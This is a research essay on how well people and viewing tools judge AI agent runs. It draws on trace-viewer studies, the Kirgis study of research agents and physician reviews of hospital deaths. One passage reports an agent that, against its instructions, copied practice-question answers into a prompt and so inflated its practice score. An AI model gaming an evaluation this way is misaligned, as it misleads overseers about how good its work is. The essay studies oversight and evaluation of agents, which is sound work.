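| AgentGUI | 8 | Look up facts in a run | 93% correct, 90 s per question | 80% correct, 145 s |
| Graphectory Viewer | 5 | Find runs with given features | 21 of 25 correct | 2 of 25 |
| VibeTrace | 20 | Multiple-choice questions on parts of runs | 95% correct, 44 s | 76% correct, 100 s |
| AgentStepper | 12 | Open questions about a run | 67% of points (median) | 64% |
| AgentStepper | 11 | Find a bug in the agent's program | 6 of 10 correct | 2 of 12 |

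In the AgentGUI study, each participant read two runs, one in each viewer, and answered 14 or 15 questions about each. The questions covered the agent's overall activity, how it had spent its time, the files it wrote, its commands and what went wrong. The quiz told participants where in the viewer to look. They were faster with the dashboard on all five kinds of question, but the difference was statistically significant only for questions about time (59 seconds) and files (74 seconds). The gain in accuracy is less certain than the gain in speed, because one participant scored only 50% with the dashboard, and without that score its average would have been about 84%.

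The gap for Graphectory Viewer is very large, but the tasks suited it. Participants had ten minutes to search 25 runs for five features, such as a command repeated at least 20 times or a tool result longer than 20,000 characters. One task was to find a thought of more than 700 characters, and the graph shows the length of each thought by the size of its arrowheads. Everyone also used the command-line viewer first, so they had already practised the same five tasks before using the graph. Jyu and colleagues acknowledge both problems. A short script could have done several of these tasks without any viewer.

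AgentStepper helped people find bugs partly because it showed them evidence that was hard to find in the logs. In one run, a tool reported success although the agent's change had never reached the code. People who could see the actual changes had a good chance of noticing this. The paper reports a statistically significant advantage for each of the two bugs, but that is hard to reconcile with three correct answers out of five with AgentStepper and one out of six without it. If AgentStepper made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur by chance about one time in five.

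### Looking up a fact and judging a strategy

Participants could answer most of the questions in these studies from the record alone. Someone reading the supplier run could answer similar questions perfectly, saying that the agent opened 100 pages, that it spent two steps on each, and that no page returned an error. They could still conclude that the agent had worked carefully and run out of steps. To see that the plan was poor, they would have to compare it with another plan, which the viewer may not show.

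Facts still help annotators judge the strategy. If they know the number of suppliers, the steps each one took and the step limit, they can work out that the plan could not have succeeded. AgentGUI saved 55 seconds per question, so an annotator who needed 15 facts would save about 14 minutes, which is a lot when a label takes half an hour. But the questions in the AgentGUI quiz determined which facts participants looked up, whereas annotators have to choose the facts themselves and won't look up the step limit unless they already suspect the plan.

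Highlighting errors doesn't help much with this either. In a case that Yan and colleagues describe, a user saw three errors marked in red. The first was harmless. The other two occurred because the agent had no tool for writing files, so it was not entirely to blame for failing to deliver its report. The user found this problem by following the red marks, but the supplier run would have none.

Some of VibeTrace's questions were about root causes, which brings them closer to strategy, but Yan and colleagues don't group the results by kind of question. Participants also chose their answers from a list, whereas an annotator normally has to come up with the explanation.

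Two runs in the AgentGUI study would have suited a question about strategy. In both, an agent had to write a prompt to help a language model answer medical questions. In the first run, it copied answers to the practice questions into the prompt, against its instructions. The prompt scored 1.00 on the practice questions but only 0.42 on the test. In the second, the agent noticed it was doing the same thing and rewrote the prompt, which scored 0.40 on the practice questions and 0.45 on the test. Participants could not have identified the better approach from the scores, because the test scores are almost the same and the practice scores are higher for the worse approach. But each participant read only one of the two runs, and none of the five kinds of question was about which approach made more sense.

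### A reasonable process and a wrong answer

People's impressions of a viewer can differ from how well they do with it. AgentStepper's users scored almost the same as the log readers on the open questions about a run, but they felt significantly more successful. Atlas's participants also felt more confident about what to do next, but this doesn't show that their judgments were better.

A display of the agent's process may even make people less critical. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to review a web agent's finished runs and judge whether its answers were correct. They tried three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's actions, text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with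 the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each summary came with different tasks, so the ranking is tentative.

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, and one added that they could have followed a similar process themselves. In the study of web-task verifiers, an annotator made the same mistake with the used Porsche. The participants were judging answers, and some of the plans they approved of may well have been good. But if a tidy picture of the process makes people trust the answer, it might also make them trust the plan.

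Like Atlas's tree, the checklist showed choices that the agent had made without asking, in this case as a list of assumptions. For example, the agent had priced a museum membership on the assumption that the family would bring no guests. Participants liked this list, and some used it to find errors. One ranked the checklist first because it showed what the agent had been unable to find. Participants also wanted to know why the information was missing, which an annotator needs to know to judge whether the task was hard or the agent searched poorly.

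Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a new interface around the checklist and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly changed, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) similarly reports that the confidence of 36 people supervising agents stayed about the same across tasks, although the share of defects they caught varied a lot.

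### An experiment on strategy judgments

To test whether a trajectory tree helps people judge strategy, researchers would again need runs whose plans they know to be good or poor. They could write two plans for the same task, have an agent follow each one 20 times, and compare how often the plans succeed and how many steps they take. They could also use these runs to measure how hard the task is under the better plan.

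The sample should then contain equal numbers of good plans that succeeded, good plans that failed, poor plans that succeeded and poor plans that failed. Someone who judged every plan by its result would be right 71% of the time in the 400 invented runs from the first section, but only half the time in a balanced sample. A higher score in the balanced sample would have to come from reading the run.

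Some people would read each run as a log, and others would read it as a tree. Each person would say whether the plan was good or poor, whether the task was hard, and what the agent should have done. The researchers could compare that last answer with the better plan to see whether someone who called the supplier plan poor had noticed the export button or was only reacting to the failure. The experiment should also record time and confidence, but score them separately from accuracy, since the studies above suggest that they can improve even when accuracy doesn't.

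A third group could read the log with the agent's deferred and ruled-out options copied into a plain list at the top. If this group did as well as the tree group, the benefit would come from collecting the alternatives in one place, and the tree would be unnecessary. The test should also include some runs where the agent never recorded a better plan that was available, and some where it ruled out a better plan for a false reason. People with the tree might do worse than log readers on those runs.

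Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the existing ones. If people judged 60% of plans correctly from the log and 75% from the tree, researchers would need about 150 verdicts per format to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 20 minutes per verdict, two formats would require 100 hours of reading. Researchers would actually need more verdicts than that, because verdicts by the same person or on the same run are not independent. The Atlas study had 14 participants who each read one run per workspace, so it could have produced only 14 verdicts per workspace.

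## Domain experts reviewing research runs and hospital records

Someone who had used the supplier portal for years would know about the export button before opening the run. Domain knowledge might therefore help an annotator more than a better viewer would, because it gives them another plan to compare with the agent's. The researchers who tested Atlas knew their own topics, but nobody checked their verdicts.

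In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) chose reviewers who had already answered the agent's research question themselves. They took the central question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credits and a separate computing budget to write its own paper on each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as if they were conference submissions.

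The first question was whether a language model's personality traits can be mapped and controlled by changing the model's weights. The second was how to detect, before anyone knows the correct answers, when a model that makes predictions from tables has become less accurate on new data. The authors rejected both of the agent's papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

They graded the finished papers, not the runs. One author, David Africa, did remark in a progress report that the agent's hypotheses became narrower as it discarded each one. But the other, Viet Nguyen, only guessed that some confusing text came from the agent's code repository, which suggests he hadn't looked there.

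Kirgis and colleagues say only that this kind of grading takes experts days. That is one reason they studied just two papers, far too few to show how often agents fail at research. Each paper also has only one published review, so the reviews can't show how well experts agree. NeurIPS has tested agreement between reviewers on ordinary submissions by having two committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

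### What the authors could tell from the papers

Nguyen objected mainly that the agent had tried a few warning signals based on the model's internal workings, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal could work. He also thought the method it recommended repeated existing work, and asked why it had rewritten a competing method when the original code was public. Africa objected that the agent seemed to have picked its five personality traits by hand. It had also trained models on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait by counting typical words, which could make the control look better than it was. Both found the writing hard to follow.

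The choice of traits, data and measures concerns strategy, as does the decision to rewrite existing code, but the complaints about writing don't. Nguyen's main objection is to a reasoning error in the paper, but it is also partly about strategy, because the mistaken conclusion gave the agent a reason to stop looking for a method that worked.

Nguyen's experience also helped him tell a poor plan from a hard task. He wrote that he knew from his own work that the signals the agent tried first don't work, whereas an outsider might have blamed careless experiments. Both authors also said that the agent's first ideas resembled their own early approaches. They therefore saw its start as sensible, and the poor part of the plan was what it did next.

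The authors also knew which faults mattered most. Language models reviewing the agent's drafts had raised many of the same problems, including the hand-picked traits, but listed them among many minor ones. The agent treated all the problems as similarly important and mostly responded by adding caveats. A human annotator who didn't know the field might also notice a major fault without seeing how serious it was.

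However, people who have already answered a question may judge other answers by how closely they resemble their own. Africa remarked that the agent's paper had missed the point of his, though he said he would leave that comment out of a real review. Both authors also knew that an AI had written the papers. *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* used more independent reviewers, sending 67 experienced doctors only to hospital organizations they had no previous connection with.

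### What only the logs showed

Most of the evidence about the agent's strategy comes from the research team, who read the logs separately.

| | Personality traits | Warning method |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Planned 42 hours, settled on a method after 5 | Rejected all six approaches within 14 hours, with about 110 left |
| Model credits spent | Just over a third | About 40% |
| Final self-review | Below the bar for acceptance | Below the bar for acceptance |

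The authors could see from the papers that the experiments were too small, but not why. When the team repeated the second question with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the experiments were again too small. That agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out different ideas, and had little left when it began to test one properly. An expert who read only the two papers could criticize both for small experiments without learning that one agent had stopped too early and the other had spent its money too fast.

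Readers can also suspect that results were produced in a way the log doesn't clearly support. Africa wrote that the results seemed to come from choices made after the fact. The team found no hidden or misrepresented experiments, and saw that the agents had dropped their more attractive claims in favour of negative results. Africa may still have been right about some choices, but readers couldn't tell from the paper alone.

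The logs also showed problems with the setup that may partly explain the agents' poor work. A software fault reset the session 14 times in one run and five times in the other, and the agent lost some of its context each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt this mattered much, because the two papers were about equally poor. The instructions also required a paper and gave the agent no option to say it had found no answer, which may have encouraged it to write up a negative result.

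Even with the logs, experts disagreed about what was wrong. Some of the study's coauthors thought the agents lacked creativity, while others blamed faulty reasoning or an inability to let go of an early conclusion. Luan and colleagues' annotators similarly agreed more often on the step where a run went wrong than on what was wrong with it.

Knowing a field also doesn't mean knowing what an agent will find difficult. Before the runs, nine of the 11 coauthors who answered a survey question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, but the agents solved every technical problem except one. Human experience can also mislead people about time, because five hours of exploration would be very short for a person, but an agent can run many experiments in that time. The small and artificial datasets are better evidence than the five hours that these agents gave up on their ideas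 too soon.

### Experts comparing two evaluation plans

Experts can agree closely when they compare two plans. Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, built EvalAgent, a system that decides how to test an AI agent and writes the code to do it. Three experts compared its work with an ordinary coding assistant's in 40 cases, without knowing which was which. They preferred EvalAgent 79.5% of the time and declared a tie 10.5% of the time. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.923.

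The experts judged evaluation plans and code, not agent runs, and the differences were often easy to see. Across 20 agents, the coding assistant's plans averaged 584 lines and its code 1,902 lines, compared with 134 and 289 for EvalAgent. In one case, the assistant's plan specified that experts would rate answers from 1 to 5, but its code only checked for keywords. A reader can spot that mismatch without judging the plan's quality.

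A model judge picked the same overall winner as most of the experts in 39 of the 40 cases, but agreed with them about which plan was better in only half. Zhou and colleagues say the model and experts disagreed about plans because plan quality is subjective. But if the kappa of 0.923 covers the ratings of plan quality, the experts agreed with one another about plans, and the model may have judged them badly.

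### Academic and industrial reviewers

*Beyond Final Answers* comes closer to comparing kinds of annotator. Its reviewers, one group from academic research and one from industrial research, spent 8 to 12 minutes on each run. The two groups agreed with a model judge at similar rates, about 65% and 60%, and the paper interprets this as a sign that they applied the same standards.

The two groups' rates of agreement with the model don't establish that the groups agreed with each other, because they could have agreed with the model about different runs. If both groups had given the same runs a plain yes or no, these rates would allow them to have agreed with each other on anywhere from 25% to 95% of the runs. The groups may also have been less independent of the model than the paper suggests. It describes the reviews as blind, but the file for each run included the model's verdict, which reviewers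 were told to ignore at first.

The reviewers were looking for invented information and didn't count inefficiency alone as a fault, so they could have passed the supplier run. Their experience is still relevant to judging strategy, because they had particular trouble with runs in which the agent began correctly, used unsuitable tools partway through and got the right answer anyway.

None of the studies described here had experts and non-experts independently judge the same agent runs. In the web study with in-house and contracted annotators, for example, the two groups labelled different runs. So these studies can't show how much domain knowledge improves judgments of strategy.

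### Poor care or severe illness

For decades, physicians have reviewed the records of patients who died in hospital to decide whether better care would have saved them. *Hospital deaths and adverse events in Brazil* describes the task as separating harm caused by poor care from harm caused by the patient's own risks and the severity of the case. Annotators of agent runs face a similar problem, because they must separate failures caused by the agent's plan from failures caused by the difficulty of the task.

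The best-known test of these judgments is Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer's *Estimating hospital deaths due to medical errors* (2001), in which physicians reviewed 111 deaths at seven US veterans' hospitals. According to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*, they judged that optimal care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths, and that 6% were probably or definitely preventable. Two earlier studies had led to a widely quoted upper estimate of 98,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. *How many deaths are due to medical error?* notes that neither had formally tested whether judgments of preventability were reliable.

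Manaseki-Holland, Lilford, Hofer and colleagues later reanalysed the 111 US deaths together with 191 British ones in *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (2016). The US deaths had 383 reviews by 13 physicians, and the British deaths had 653 reviews by 22. All the reviewers were practising clinicians who had trained for at least a day and used a form that guided them through the record. They judged whether each death was preventable on a five-point scale, then estimated the likelihood from 0 to 100.

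The reliability of a single review is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between cases. On the five-point scale, it was about a quarter:

| Source of variation in ratings | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between cases | 27% | 23% |
| Some reviewers being stricter than others | 14% | 17% |
| Everything else | 58% | 60% |

The last row combines any inconsistency in individual reviewers' judgments with any disagreement about particular cases that general strictness doesn't explain. The data can't separate the two because nobody reviewed the same record twice. Either way, correcting for strict and lenient reviewers would remove only a small part of the noise. The finer scale from 0 to 100 didn't help either, with reliabilities of 27% and 22%.

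Like annotators of agent runs, physicians agree more about what happened than about who or what was to blame. In a Dutch study, *Adverse events at the end of life of hospital patients*, when one reviewer found a predefined warning sign in a record, the other did too 97.4% of the time, but when one decided that care had caused harm, the other agreed only 63.0% of the time. *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* reports that when a hospital committee reviewed the same records again, reliability was good on whether there had been harm but only fair on whether the harm had been preventable.

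### Averaging twelve reviews

Averaging several independent reviews of the same case makes the result more reliable. If one review has reliability r, the average of k reviews has reliability

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.25, this gives:

| Independent reviews | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.57 |
| 12 | 0.80 |

Manaseki-Holland and colleagues therefore estimate that a reliable decision about one death would take 12 reviews. At half an hour each, 12 reviews of an agent run would take six hours. In most of the agent studies described here, one to three people labeled each run.

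Unreliable ratings can also make a rare problem look common. In both countries, about 9% of individual reviews called the death probably or definitely preventable. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues estimated that, with the noise removed, a typical reviewer would have given that verdict for less than 1% of deaths.

Low reliability would make the drop less surprising. Suppose ratings follow a bell curve and a single review has a reliability of 0.25. The true scores of the cases would then vary only half as much as the ratings. A cut-off exceeded by 9% of single ratings is 1.34 standard deviations above the mean rating. Measured in standard deviations of the true scores, it is 2.68 above the mean, so only about 0.4% of cases would truly exceed it. Most of the high ratings would come from reviewers judging ordinary cases unusually harshly.

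The same thing could happen if researchers counted the runs that one annotator labelled as having a poor plan. If few plans were poor, the count would probably be too high. If about half were poor, the errors would roughly cancel out, although many individual labels would still be wrong.

Errors cancel out when researchers average over many cases, so they need fewer reviews per case to compare groups than to judge a single case. Reviewing each of 200 runs once might show which of two agents usually plans better without showing which runs had poor plans. But the sample has to be large enough. Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015), in *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review*, argued that a British government plan to rank hospitals by reviewing 2,000 deaths a year would not work, partly because individual deaths are difficult to judge.

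Averaging reviewers' judgments can't remove a bias they share. In *Unexpected death within 72 hours of emergency department visit*, two experts independently judged whether there had been errors and agreed very strongly. But both knew that the patients had died, and the study could not rule out that this had biased them in the same way. Sharing a profession can have a similar effect. In the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's newsletter (2001), a critic suggested that many of Hayward and Hofer's reviewers wanted, at least unconsciously, to show that medical errors were less common than people said.

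Discussion between reviewers may not improve reliability much either. Hofer, Bernstein and colleagues gave their finding as the title of a 2000 paper, *Discussion between reviewers does not improve reliability of peer review of hospital quality*, which Manaseki-Holland and colleagues cite. Several of the agent studies settled disagreements by discussion, which produces a single label but not necessarily a more reliable one.

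### How far the comparison goes

Physicians and annotators both read a long record, usually know how it ended, and have to imagine how a different decision would have turned out. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues think physicians should rate the quality of care instead of estimating whether a death was preventable. They note that people are bad at imagining alternatives and that physicians rate care more harshly after a bad outcome. An annotator could likewise rate the plan without saying whether a better one would have succeeded. The annotator would have one less thing to guess, though this wouldn't remove outcome bias.

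The figure of 12 reviews doesn't carry over directly to agent runs, because reliability depends on how much the cases differ. Most of these patients would probably have died whatever the hospital did, so there was little real difference for reviewers to detect. If a set of runs had four times as much real variance in the quality of plans and the same amount of noise, the reliability of a single review would rise from 0.25 to 0.57, and three reviews would be enough to reach 0.8.

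Agent runs could also be harder to judge because annotators have no agreed standard for how an agent should do a task such as looking for suppliers' certificates. Medicine has shared standards. In the Dutch study, harm counts as potentially preventable when care falls below what can be expected of the professional or hospital. However, software can record every action an agent takes, while hospital records sometimes lack items such as laboratory reports.

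The biggest difference is that researchers can have an agent repeat a task to see whether another plan would have worked, which a physician can't do with a patient. Repeating long research runs is expensive, though. At up to $3,000 in model credits each, 20 repeats of one of Kirgis and colleagues' runs could cost $60,000, not counting computing costs. For work like that, having several experts read the log may still be the cheaper way to judge the plan.
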